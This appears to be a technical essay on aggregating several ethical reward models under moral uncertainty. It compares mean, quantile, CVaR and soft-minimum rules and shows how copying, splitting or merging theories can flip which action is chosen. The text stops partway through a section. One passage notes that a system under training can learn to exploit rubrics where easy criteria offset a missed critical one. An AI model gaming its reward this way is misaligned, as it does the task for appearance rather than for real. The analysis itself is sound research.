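# How dividing or merging ethical theories changes the lower quantile and CVaR of combined reward models

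## Combining ethical reward models, and what counts as one theory

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the relevant facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal out or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the nets would achieve and still not know whether she has to buy them, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. People deciding which ethical standard an AI system should follow face much the same uncertainty.

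Philosophers describe uncertainty about which moral theory is correct with two quantities. A credence is a degree of belief that a theory is correct, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and the credences in all the theories under consideration add up to 1. Choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a theory favours an option. Not every theory supplies such numbers. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that Kant's does, because it ranks murder as worse than lying without specifying by how much. With both quantities, one can maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC) by multiplying each theory's number for an option by the credence in that theory, adding up the results, and taking the option with the highest total.

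Developers of language models already use reward models, which are learned functions that score an AI system's outputs and resemble choiceworthiness functions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the system to produce responses with high scores. A designer could use a separate reward model for each ethical theory. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, gave each theory its own reward function in small simulated trolley problems and weighted each theory by its credence. They suggest taking the credences from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders. For language models, *MoralReason* (2025) describes training with separate rewards for utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning. The training shifted models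 towards utilitarianism and deontology but not towards virtue ethics, to which the base model already leaned.

### Five models and two actions

Suppose a designer has five reward models, one for each of five moral views, and gives each model a weight of 0.2. A moral view is a broad ethical position that may have several versions. Utilitarianism judges actions by the wellbeing they produce, deontology by duties and rules, virtue ethics by the character they express, contractualism by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the ethics of care by what relationships of dependence require. The models score two actions, A and B. The scores are made up, but A could be a lie that does a great deal of good, and B a cautious half-measure.

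| Reward model | Weight | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.2 | 9 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Virtue | 0.2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Contractualist | 0.2 | 7 | 5 |
| Care | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

To choose between A and B, the designer needs a rule that turns each column into one number.

### Four rules for combining the scores

The mean is the weighted sum of the scores, and with credences as weights it is MEC. Action A scores 5.8 and B scores 4.7, so the mean favors A. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), sums and averages are also the current default for turning scores on a rubric (a checklist of criteria for a good response) into a single reward. The trouble is that high scores can compensate for low ones, as the utilitarian 9 offsets the deontological 2 in the example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same effect in rubrics,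 where a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward on easier ones, and a system under training can learn to exploit this.

If we take the minimum, a high score under one theory cannot offset a low score under another. A gets 2 and B gets 4, so B wins. The minimum also ignores the weights, so a theory with a credence of 0.01 can determine an action's score as easily as one with 0.6. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean and the minimum as two ends of one scale. It imagines an adversary who shifts probability towards the low scores and incurs a penalty for each shift. If the penalty is too large for any shift to be worthwhile, the result is the mean; if there is no penalty, the result is the minimum. The paper's reward models are imperfect estimates of a single thing, what people would prefer, whereas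 the five models above represent different views about what matters. The arithmetic still applies to them, but the paper's reasons for pessimism do not carry over as they stand.

Between these ends lies the lower quantile. At level α it is the lowest score such that models with a total weight of at least α score the action there or below:

Q_α = min{x : total weight of models scoring ≤ x is at least α}

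The lower quantile Q_α is the score at which the weights, added from the lowest score up, first reach a total of α. For A at α = 0.25, the total is 0.2 after the deontological model's score of 2 and 0.4 after the care model's 5, so Q_0.25 is 5. For B, the total is still below 0.25 after the utilitarian model's 4 and reaches it at the virtue model's 4.5, so Q_0.25 is 4.5. A therefore ranks higher, and its low deontological score doesn't affect the result because that model's weight of 0.2 is less than 0.25.

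Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average score over the worst α share of the weight:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q_u du

For A, the worst quarter of the weight consists of the whole deontological model (0.2) and a quarter of the care model (0.05). That gives (0.2 × 2 + 0.05 × 5) / 0.25 = 2.6. For B it is (0.2 × 4 + 0.05 × 4.5) / 0.25 = 4.1, so B scores higher.

A's CVaR of 2.6 depends on counting only part of the care model. CVaR is often defined as the mean of all scores at or below the quantile, but Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) point out in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that this definition works only where the weight is spread continuously, without lumps. Here it would give A the plain average of 2 and 5, which is 3.5. They instead use a formula that chooses the threshold σ to maximize σ minus 1/α times the average shortfall below σ. With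 σ = 5, that is 5 − 4 × 0.6, or 2.6 again.

CVaR can also be calculated by reassigning the weights to make the average as low as possible, without letting any weight grow by more than a factor of 1/α. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) presents this form for a different use, but here it shows the shift in influence. At α = 0.25, the deontological model's weight in judging A rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the care model keeps 0.2, and the other three fall to zero.

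| Rule | Action A | Action B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.8 | 4.7 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 4 | B |
| Q_0.25 | 5 | 4.5 | A |
| CVaR_0.25 | 2.6 | 4.1 | B |
| CVaR_0.8 | 5.0 | 4.625 | A |

Which action scores higher depends on the level α as well as the rule. With the quantile, B scores higher up to α = 0.2, and A scores higher above that. With CVaR, B scores higher until α = 0.65, where the two actions tie at about 4.54. A scores higher above that level, including at α = 1, where CVaR is the mean.

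### Caution without a veto

A designer has reason to consider the lower quantile and CVaR if they do not want high scores to hide low ones, but also do not want to give a veto to every view with very little credence. A model with weight 0.01 can determine the minimum by itself. It cannot by itself lower Q_0.25 to its own score, and it makes up at most 4 percent of the weight in the CVaR_0.25 average.

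Unlike the lower quantile, CVaR depends on how low the scores below the quantile are. If the deontological score for A drops from 2 to −100, Q_0.25 stays at 5, while the mean falls to −14.6 and CVaR_0.25 to −79. The quantile's insensitivity can be seen as a merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the worry that a small credence in a theory with extreme stakes could dominate a decision, and a quantile prevents this for any theory whose weight is small enough. The insensitivity can also be seen as a defect. Javed and colleagues prefer CVaR partly because a quantile ignores rare outcomes that may be catastrophic. For moral theories, this defect looks serious to anyone who thinks a one-in-five chance of doing something atrocious should matter.

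Evidence that such rules help comes from settings with several objectives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained reward models on data in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25.1 percent of prompts designed to break a chatbot's safeguards. Their alternative learns a distribution of scores for each response. Its rate was 32.1 percent without the quantile rule and 13.4 percent when responses were ranked by the 0.01 quantile of that distribution. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 percent, two points below the ordinary model. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, combined up to 17 reward signals by a soft minimum, roughly the mean less a penalty for disagreement. On HealthBench, a test of medical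 answers, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 with their method and 0.207 with a rival one. Neither experiment included a reward model for an ethical theory, so both support caution across objectives in general, and the case for caution across ethical theories still rests on argument.

All of this assumes that a 5 from one model means the same as a 5 from another. Ecoffet and Lehman note that a theory measured in "micro-utils" would outweigh one measured in "utils" under MEC, and they doubt that utilitarianism and deontology share any scale. Equal weights do not solve this problem. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* reports that a judge using a rubric can correctly tell satisfied criteria from unsatisfied ones, but separate their scores more widely on some criteria than on others, so equally weighted criteria contribute unequally.

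The mean only requires that differences in score be comparable between theories, but the minimum, the quantile and CVaR also require a common zero. If we add 3 to both deontological scores, making them 5 and 8, A's lead over B in the mean stays at 1.1 because both actions gain equally. But the minimum now favours A, by 5 to 4, and so does CVaR_0.25, by 5 to 4.1. The example assumes a common zero. It also keeps the weights fixed across situations, a simplification that *Accounting for Context* (2026) disputes. The paper shows that a broad class of methods for aggregating moral evaluations violates the weak Pareto principle, which forbids choosing against a unanimous preference, and attributes this to the methods' neglect of context.

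### A tail across models, not across responses

Recent papers on RLHF often use CVaR, but usually for purposes other than combining reward models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples many of a system's responses to a single prompt, scores them with a single reward model, and averages the scores of the worst α share. Its quantile is defined in the same way as Q_α above, but over responses instead of reward models. Ni and Lai likewise average over the worst share of complete trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a system passes through. Both methods aim to prevent rare bad outputs.

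CVaR across responses does not protect a minority moral view. If a system takes action A every time and its reward is the average of the five models, every response scores 5.8. CVaR across responses is then 5.8 at every level, because the deontological model's score of 2 was averaged with the others before CVaR was applied. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2026) is closer to this subject but also combines the theories before applying a tail measure. It forms a weighted sum of consequentialist, deontological and virtue-ethical terms for each case, such as a loan application, and then penalizes the shortfall over the morally worst cases, so the tail is made up of applicants rather than theories.

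The closest precedent for using a tail measure across reward models is the work of Javed and colleagues. A robot learning from human demonstrations cannot tell which of many reward functions the demonstrator had in mind, so Javed and colleagues give each candidate function a probability, compute how well a policy does under each, and optimize a blend of the mean and the CVaR of those results. Replacing the candidate functions with ethical theories and the probabilities with credences gives the rule defined above. Their α is a confidence level, commonly 0.9 or more, so their 0.95 corresponds to 0.05 here.

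### When one theory could be two

Nobody has defended the choice of five models in the table. Aijaz and colleagues work with three broad theories, and a designer who followed them would probably file contractualism under deontology. Ecoffet and Lehman remark that utilitarianism and deontology each have many variants, some of which may not be comparable with one another. MacAskill and colleagues use "theory" for either a complete doctrine, such as one particular form of utilitarianism, or a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Deciding what counts as one theory and what counts as two is called individuation, and philosophers of moral uncertainty know its difficulties as the theory-individuation problem. The designer needs to know whether the choice between A and B would change if deontology were split into two models, or if two of the five models were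 merged. No published study appears to have tested this on ethical reward models combined by a quantile or CVaR, so the answers for the example have to be worked out from the definitions.

A designer can increase the number of models by copying one or splitting it into parts that give identical scores, as when two teams each supply the same deontological model under different names. The designer can also add versions that differ, such as a Kantian model and a rights-based one, which would agree on many actions and disagree on some. A model whose scores differ only slightly from another's is a near-duplicate. Merging replaces two or more models with one, and coarsening is the general term for replacing several theories or principles with one that represents them all. Rubric designers face the same choice at a smaller scale. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* discusses methods that keep the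 weighted mean but change what counts as one scored item, for instance by grouping criteria that must all be met.

Each of these changes leaves open how to set the weights. Under conserved weight, the parts of a split theory share its old weight, so two deontological models would get 0.1 each and deontology's total would stay at 0.2. Under equal weight per model, each of n models gets 1/n, so six models would get a sixth each and deontology's total would rise to a third only because two models now represent it. The two conventions give the same weights for the original five models, so it is easy to adopt one without noticing.

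In a useful comparison with voting theory, MacAskill and colleagues treat each moral theory as a voter and each option as a candidate. A theory's vote is proportional to the credence it receives, much as the votes of European Council member states are proportional to their populations. In one of their cases, a judge named Julia can convict an innocent man, call for a retrial or acquit him. She divides her credence among a utilitarian theory (35 percent), common-sense morality (34 percent) and a deontological theory (31 percent). If Julia distinguished a retrial in spring from one in autumn, she would add a candidate, whereas distinguishing two forms of deontology would add a voter.

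The literature raises worries about how to count options and about how to count theories, and the two are easy to confuse. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the objection that the Borda Rule, a voting method that awards points by rank, gives results that depend on how one individuates options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar complaint against choosing whichever option is most likely to be right. Both objections concern options, which are the candidates in a vote. Reward models that score actions are the voters, and a rule that is unaffected by duplicate candidates may still be affected by duplicate voters.

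## Copying a reward model or splitting it into identical parts

In the simplest case, the designer replaces the deontological model with two exact copies of it. Under conserved weight, the quantile, CVaR and mean don't change. Under equal weight per model, all three can change, and this one duplication is enough to switch the choice from A to B under Q_0.25. These results follow from the definitions and the made-up scores.

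### When the parts share the old weight

For a given action, let F(x) be the total weight of the models that score it at x or below. Suppose we split a model with weight w and score s into parts that all score s and whose weights add up to w. The original model adds w to F(x) if x is at least s and nothing otherwise, and the parts together add the same amount. The split therefore leaves F(x) unchanged for every x.

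The quantile depends only on F, so it stays the same at every level. CVaR and the mean also stay the same because they are averages of quantiles. This holds for every action, so the ranking of actions does not change. By the same proof, merging identical models changes nothing if the merged model receives their combined weight.

Mathematicians who study financial risk have a name for the property behind this proof. As Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, define it, a risk measure is law invariant if it gives the same value to any two quantities with the same cumulative distribution. The quantile and CVaR are two of their examples, although they write for losses, so their bad tail is at the top. Nguyen (2026), in *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences*, proves that law invariance and four other axioms leave only one family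 of rules, the weighted averages of quantiles:

W = ∫₀¹ Q_u dμ(u)

Here μ is a fixed set of weights over the levels u. This family includes a single quantile, CVaR, the mean, and a blend of the mean and CVaR like the one Javed and colleagues optimize. Splitting a reward model into identical parts whose weights add up to the original weight doesn't change the value that any rule in the family gives.

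For a fixed set of five equally weighted models, law invariance would only require that swapping the models' scores around makes no difference. The condition is stronger here because Nguyen assumes a probability space that one can subdivide indefinitely. It therefore also covers splitting, since one model with weight 0.2 and two identical models with weight 0.1 each give the same distribution.

The minimum doesn't depend on the weights, and a copy adds no new score, so A's minimum stays at 2 and B's at 4 however many copies the designer adds.

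### Copying everyone, and what the axioms leave open

If every model gets equal weight, copying is still harmless when the designer copies each model the same number of times. For example, if five views have two models each, each model has a weight of 0.1, so each view keeps its total weight of 0.2.

Welfare economists have a similar condition for populations, called replication invariance. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, defines it as the requirement that one distribution of wellbeing is at least as good as another if and only if this remains true when k identical people replace each person in both. Sakamoto proves that leximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition, equal treatment of persons, the strong Pareto principle and a strong ban on imposing a great sacrifice on one person for slight benefits to many.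 Leximin compares the lowest scores first, then the second lowest if those tie, and so on. CVaR satisfies replication invariance but avoids this result because it violates the ban, since in a large enough group one person's great loss makes up only a small part of the worst α share.

Replication invariance does not apply when the designer copies only one model. The analogy with people also fails in this case, because a second badly-off person has a claim of their own, but a second copy of a deontological model gives no further reason to believe deontology.

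The axioms that economists use to justify quantiles don't determine how to count copies either. Chambers (2007), in *Ordinal aggregation and quantiles*, studies how to combine several people's comparable utilities into one social utility. The main requirement, ordinal covariance, is that applying the same increasing transformation to everybody's utility should transform the social utility in the same way. According to *Quantiles and Medians* (2005), a rule that satisfies this requirement and never falls when scores rise must be a quantile, but the weights behind it need not be ordinary probabilities. They may form a capacity, which gives each group of models a weight that need not equal the sum of its members' weights. A capacity could give two copies of a deontological model the same combined weight as one. A designer who uses a quantile can therefore still choose whether to add up weights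 model by model.

### One extra deontological model

Suppose the designer now adds a copy of the deontological model to the original five and gives all six equal weight, so deontology's total weight rises to a third.

| Rule | A and B with five models | A and B with the copy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | B both times |
| Q_0.25 | 5 and 4.5 | 2 and 4.5 | A, then B |
| CVaR_0.25 | 2.6 and 4.1 | 2 and 4.17 | B both times |
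| CVaR_0.8 | 5.0 and 4.625 | 4.29 and 4.69 | A, then B |
| Mean | 5.8 and 4.7 | 5.17 and 4.75 | A both times |

The quantile changes because the two deontological models together have more than a quarter of the weight, so the cumulative weight already reaches 0.25 at A's score of 2. For CVaR_0.8, the worst 80 percent of the weight is 4.8 of the six models. For A, these are the two deontological models, the care and virtue models, and four fifths of the contractualist one, which gives (2 + 2 + 5 + 6 + 0.8 × 7) / 4.8 = 4.29.

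Copying a model can also reverse the choice under the mean, though it takes two copies rather than the one needed under the quantile. Over the five original models, A's scores add up to 5.5 more than B's. Each copy of the deontological model reduces this difference by 3, because the model scores A at 2 and B at 5. One copy leaves A's total 2.5 higher, and a second puts B ahead, with a mean of 4.79 to A's 4.71.

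### Capture: how many copies fix the quantile

Take a view that gives an action the lowest score of all, and let k models stand for it alongside n − 1 others. Under equal weight per model, the view's total weight is k/(n − 1 + k). The quantile equals the view's score as soon as this weight reaches α, which happens when

k ≥ α(n − 1)/(1 − α).

With four other models and α = 0.25, the right-hand side is 1.33, so two identical models are enough to capture the quantile. This number does not depend on how far their scores fall below the others. If the other models all score an action at 5, two identical models capture the quantile whether they score it at 4.9 or −100, but the quantile drops to 4.9 in the first case and −100 in the second.

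The table gives the smallest number of models with which a lowest-scoring view captures the quantile.

| Level α | 4 other models | 19 other models | 99 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 7 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 19 | 99 |

An entry of 1 means that the view needs no extra copies, because a single model already has a weight of at least α. At that threshold, both the quantile and CVaR equal the view's score, because the worst α share of the weight consists entirely of that view. Below the threshold, each added copy pulls CVaR closer to the view's score, while the quantile may not move until the last copy is added.

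Raising an action's quantile by copying is much harder than lowering it. If a view gives an action the highest score, the quantile equals that score only when all the other models together have a weight below α, which requires k > (1 − α)(n − 1)/α. With four others and α = 0.25, the view needs thirteen models. A group that supplies reward models could therefore block an action it dislikes with one extra copy, but would need twelve to push through an action that nobody else rates as highly.

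### Dilution: how copies of other views remove a protection

Copying one model can also reduce the influence of another. Let α = 0.15. With five equally weighted models, the deontological model's weight of 0.2 exceeds α, so its score of 2 is A's quantile. B's quantile is 4, the utilitarian score, so B wins. Adding two copies of the utilitarian model brings the total to seven and lowers the deontological model's weight to 1/7, or about 0.143. This is less than α, so A's quantile rises to 5, the care model's score. B's quantile stays at 4, so A wins.

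The extra models need not be utilitarian. Two more copies of the virtue, contractualist or care model would also reduce deontology's weight to 1/7 and make A the winner, because only the total number of models matters for the deontological score. Under equal weight, a lone model that gives an action the lowest score sets its quantile only if there are at most 1/α models. If a designer keeps α at 0.05 and lets the collection grow from 20 models to 21, a view with a single model can no longer set the quantile this way, perhaps without the designer intending it.

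This matters when the number of scores varies from prompt to prompt. Montero and colleagues train on rubrics with 5 to 17 criteria, depending on the question, and weight each active criterion equally. If a designer replaced their soft minimum with Q_0.1, a single failed criterion would determine the result on a ten-item rubric but have no effect on an eleven-item one.

Dilution affects CVaR much less. At α = 0.15, the two utilitarian copies raise A's CVaR only from 2 to 2.14, because the deontological model still makes up about 95 percent of the worst 0.15 of the weight. B's CVaR stays at 4. The designer would have to add twelve utilitarian copies for A to win.

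### How far a shift in weight can move each score

Suppose all the scores for an action lie within a range of width R, and a share δ of the total weight moves from some models to others. The mean can change by at most δR, because the scores of any two models differ by at most R.

The threshold formula of Javed and colleagues gives CVaR as the largest value over all thresholds. At any threshold within the range, each model's shortfall lies between 0 and R, so moving a share δ of the weight changes the average shortfall by at most δR. The formula divides that average by α, so its value at each threshold changes by at most δR/α. The largest of these values, CVaR, therefore also changes by at most δR/α.

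The quantile has no such bound in terms of δ. If the weight at the bottom of the range is just under α and the rest is at the top, an arbitrarily small shift can move the quantile by R. Shapiro and Li illustrate the contrast with a two-point distribution that puts weight τ on a loss of 1 and the rest on a loss of 0. As τ grows, the quantile stays at 0 until τ reaches α and then jumps to 1, whereas CVaR rises as τ/α and levels off at 1.

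Adding a copy of one model to n equally weighted models raises that model's total weight from 1/n to 2/(n + 1), an increase of δ = (n − 1)/(n(n + 1)). For five models, δ is 0.133. A's scores run from 2 to 9, so their range R is 7.

| Rule | Largest possible shift | Bound for A | Actual shift in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δR | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| CVaR_0.8 | δR/0.8 | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| CVaR_0.25 | δR/0.25 | 3.73 | 0.6 |
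| Q_0.25 | R | 7 | 3 |

With a hundred models, adding one copy of a model can move the mean by at most 1 percent of the range of scores and CVaR_0.25 by at most 4 percent. The quantile can still move by the full range, but only if the scores have a large gap exactly where the cumulative weight reaches α.

Moving weight around entirely above the quantile, or entirely below it, leaves the quantile unchanged. Bellini and Peri (2021) call this property locality in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*. For example, the designer could transfer all of the utilitarian model's weight to the contractualist one, and A would keep its Q_0.25 of 5. The quantile changes only when enough weight crosses it. For A the margin is 0.05, the difference between deontology's weight of 0.2 and the level of 0.25. Adding one copy of the deontological model raises deontology's total weight by more than twice that margin.

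This ordering may surprise readers who know these measures from finance, where the quantile has a reputation for stability. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) reports that CVaR estimated from past losses is much more sensitive to one additional data point than the quantile is. The two results are compatible because the added data point may be far more extreme than any earlier one, and an extreme score pulls down CVaR but not the quantile. A copy adds no new score, so R stays the same and only the weights change. The quantile therefore protects well against one absurd score but poorly against miscounted models. Its good record in finance also depends on having many observations, which keep neighbouring values close together, whereas five moral views that disagree sharply leave wide gaps between scores.

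### Interpolated quantiles

Standard software often computes a different quantile from the one defined above. By default, NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch's *torch.quantile* sort the n scores, take the score at position α(n − 1), counting from zero, and interpolate linearly between the two nearest scores if the position is not a whole number. For the scores 0 and 10 at α = 0.25, the position is 0.25 and the result is 2.5. If every model is doubled, the scores are 0, 0, 10 and 10, the position is 0.75, and the result is 0. Doubling leaves each view's share unchanged, so the quantile defined above is 0 in both cases.

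Interpolation thus breaks replication invariance, which can change which action is chosen. At α = 0.15, A's interpolated score is 3.8 with the five original models and 3.05 with ten models, two per view. An action that every model scored at 3.5 would rank below A with five models and above it with ten.

Copying models can still change the ranking when interpolation is turned off. PyTorch's "lower" option rounds the position down to a whole number. At α = 0.24, the position among five models is 0.96, which rounds to 0 and selects the lowest score, so B beats A by 4 to 2. Among ten models, the position is 2.16, which rounds to 2 and selects the third lowest score, so A beats B by 5 to 4.5. The definition gives A 5 and B 4.5 in both cases. The option that matches the definition is called "inverted_cdf" in NumPy and SciPy, and PyTorch has no equivalent. According to the SciPy manual, the results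 of all its other methods, except an averaged version of this one, depend on the total number of observations as well as their proportions.

Conserving weight also requires software that accepts weights. PyTorch's quantile function does not, and NumPy's accepts them only with the "inverted_cdf" method. NumPy developer Berg explained this restriction in *Merging very limited weights support for quantiles/percentiles*, noting that a weight can mean how often an observation occurred, a correction for biased sampling, or how precise a measurement is, and that there is hardly any literature on how these meanings interact with interpolation. SciPy treats weights as repetition counts. Credences that add up to 1 do not fit that interpretation, so passing them to SciPy's default method may give a number with no clear meaning.

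Statisticians have tried to remove the quantile's jumps by smoothing. Akinshin (2023), in *Weighted quantile estimators*, found that several packages for the statistical language R gave a median of 100 for the values 0, 1 and 100 when the middle value had a weight of zero, and a median of 1 when it had a weight of 0.00001. Akinshin's remedy averages all the sorted values, with most of the weight near the target level. The width of this averaging depends on an effective number of observations, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 5 for five models with weights of 0.2. Splitting the deontological model into two halves with weights of 0.1 raises this number to about 5.6, so the smoothed estimate changes even though the total weight of the two halves is still 0.2. This makes sense for samples, where more observations mean more information, but a split reward model contains no more information than the original.

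### The soft minimum

The soft minimum that Montero and colleagues use has the form

−(1/c) ln((1/M) Σ e^(−c·s_j)),

where M is the number of reward signals, s_j is the score from signal j after standardization, and c is a positive constant that sets how cautious the rule is. Near c = 0 the result is close to the mean, and as c grows it approaches the minimum. Doubling every signal doubles both the sum and M, so the result stays the same. Copying a single signal does change it, unlike the true minimum.

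Applying the soft minimum formula directly to the scores in the running example with c = 0.25 gives 5.11 for A and 4.68 for B. Adding one copy of the deontological model changes these to 4.39 and 4.73, which switches the choice to B. The effect shrinks as c increases. Adding one copy to n models can lower the soft minimum by at most ln(2n/(n + 1))/c, which is 0.51/c for five models. At c = 10 that is about 0.05, which can change the choice only if two actions are nearly tied.

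To make the soft minimum immune to exact splits, the designer has to replace the equal shares 1/M with weights w_j that add up to 1, giving −(1/c) ln Σ w_j e^(−c·s_j). This depends only on how the weight is distributed over the scores, so the earlier proof covers it. Multiplying the rewards by the weights instead, for instance by halving the reward from each of two copies, would have no effect in the method of Montero and colleagues, because standardizing each signal cancels any constant factor applied beforehand. Applying the factor after standardization makes a bad score less bad, whereas halving a weight makes the same score count half as much. When Montero and colleagues multiplied one weak signal by 0.2 after standardization while training a 3-billion-parameter model, the signal still had 0.83 of an equal share of the influence on the result.

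## Adding versions that differ, and merging principles

Splitting a moral view into exact copies has no effect if the copies share its original weight, but versions of a view usually disagree somewhere. Dietrich (2019), in *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, notes that the theories a person hesitates between may differ in only one parameter, such as how much priority to give the worse off or how steeply to discount future wellbeing. Replacing one model with several such versions spreads out the scores, even if the view keeps its total weight and average score.

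### Versions that average to the original score

Suppose the designer splits the utilitarian model into two versions with a weight of 0.1 each. One counts the wellbeing of future generations and scores A at 18, while the other excludes it and scores A at 0. Both score B at 4, as before. The average of 18 and 0 is 9, the old utilitarian score, so A's mean stays at 5.8. But the worst quarter of the weight now consists of the version that scores A at 0 (0.1) and three quarters of the deontological model's weight (0.15), so A's CVaR_0.25 falls from 2.6 to 1.2.

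This split also switches the choice from A to B under Q_0.25 and CVaR_0.8. The scores of 0 and 2 together have a weight of 0.3, so A's Q_0.25 drops from 5 to 2, below B's 4.5. A's CVaR_0.8 drops from 5.0 to 4.125, below B's 4.625.

Economists call such a change a mean-preserving spread. It never lowers the variance, but a higher variance alone does not make one distribution a mean-preserving spread of another, as *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) points out. Under a mean-preserving spread, CVaR can only stay the same or fall. In the threshold formula for CVaR, the shortfall max(σ − s, 0) at a fixed threshold σ is a convex function of the score s, so its average over several scores is at least as large as its value at their average. Splitting therefore cannot reduce the average shortfall at any threshold, so it cannot raise CVaR. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped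 Risk Measures* (2023) gives both this result and its converse, that if two distributions have the same mean and one has a CVaR at least as low as the other's at every level, the first is a mean-preserving spread of the second.

Many disagreements between versions have no effect, because an action's CVaR stays the same when all the versions score the action on the same side of its old quantile. At α = 0.25, the two utilitarian versions could score A as far apart as 13 and 5 without changing its CVaR, because neither score is below the quantile of 5. With scores of 14 and 4, CVaR_0.25 falls slightly, to 2.4.

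### Merging deontology and contractualism

Merging principles by weighted average reverses this operation, so CVaR can only stay the same or rise. Rahsepar and Xanthos (2020), in *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures*, study this property for financial risk. A risk measure is dilatation monotone if replacing the outcomes in each group with their average never increases the risk. They show that every law-invariant measure has this property if it also satisfies a weak form of convexity and a continuity condition. CVaR and the weighted soft minimum both have the property.

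Suppose the designer decides that deontology and contractualism are both theories of duty and merges them into one "duty-based" model with a weight of 0.4. The new model scores A at 4.5, the average of 2 and 7, and B at 5.

| Rule | A and B before the merger | A and B after | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 and 4 | 4.5 and 4 | B, then A |
| Q_0.25 | 5 and 4.5 | 4.5 and 4.5 | A, then a tie |
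| CVaR_0.25 | 2.6 and 4.1 | 4.5 and 4.1 | B, then A |
| CVaR_0.8 | 5.0 and 4.625 | 5.0 and 4.625 | A both times |
| Mean | 5.8 and 4.7 | 5.8 and 4.7 | A both times |

Under CVaR_0.25, the merger switches the choice from B to A, although the credences and the original theories' scores for both actions are unchanged. B won before the merger because of the deontological score of 2, which has now been averaged with the contractualist 7. CVaR_0.8 stays the same because the two scores that were averaged were already entirely inside the worst 80 percent.

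The result also depends on which views the designer merges. There are ten ways to merge two of the five models by averaging. Under CVaR_0.25, A wins if deontology is merged with contractualism (4.5 to 4.1) or utilitarianism (5.1 to 4.5). B still wins if deontology is merged with virtue ethics (4.15 to 4) or care (4.1 to 3.5), and in all six mergers that don't involve deontology. Two designers with the same scores and credences would therefore choose different actions if one merged deontology with contractualism and the other merged it with virtue ethics.

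Rules that penalize variance have the same weakness, but they make it easier to see what a merger removes. One of the rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) takes the mean of the scores minus λ times their variance. With λ = 0.25, the merger raises A's combined score from 4.46 to 5.09 and leaves B's at 4.66, so this choice also switches to A. The variance of A's individual scores falls from 5.36 to 2.86. The difference of 2.5 is the variance within the duty-based group multiplied by the group's weight.

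Variance always splits into a part between groups and a part within them. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Jensen gaps and the decomposition principle*, prove that a law-invariant measure of spread splits this way only if it is a Jensen gap, meaning the average of some function of the scores minus that function of the average score. The distance between the mean and CVaR is not a Jensen gap. For A at α = 0.25, that distance is 3.2, but the part between groups is 1.3 and the part within them is 1.0, which leaves 0.9 unexplained. So a designer who uses CVaR can't simply report how much disagreement a merger has absorbed and add it back later.

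### A quantile can move either way

In the duty-based merger, A's quantile fell while its CVaR_0.25 rose. Other mergers raise the quantile. For example, three models might score an action at 0, 10 and 6, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Merging the first two gives one model with a score of 5 and a weight of 0.6. Q_0.25 rises from 0 to 5, but Q_0.5 falls from 6 to 5. CVaR rises at both levels, from 0 to 5 at α = 0.25 and from 2.4 to 5 at α = 0.5.

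This happens because a quantile depends only on how much weight lies on each side of a score. Before the merger, 0.3 of the weight was below 5, which was enough to determine Q_0.25 but not Q_0.5. The merger moves that weight up to 5 and another 0.3 down to 5. *Efficient frontiers for portfolios under SSD and law-invariant risk measures* (2022) describes the difference between the quantile and CVaR in terms of stochastic dominance. Both are consistent with first-order dominance, so neither falls when scores rise. Only CVaR is also consistent with second-order dominance, under which a narrower spread is an improvement too.

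The same example in reverse is awkward for anyone who uses a quantile out of caution. If the designer starts with the merged model and then discovers that the view has two versions, one of which gives the action a 0, Q_0.5 goes up.

### How far near-duplicates can move the result

The changes so far have been large because the scores were far apart. Now let the designer replace a view of weight w with versions that split this weight and score within ε of the original. CVaR then changes by at most min(1, w/α) × ε, and the quantile by at most ε.

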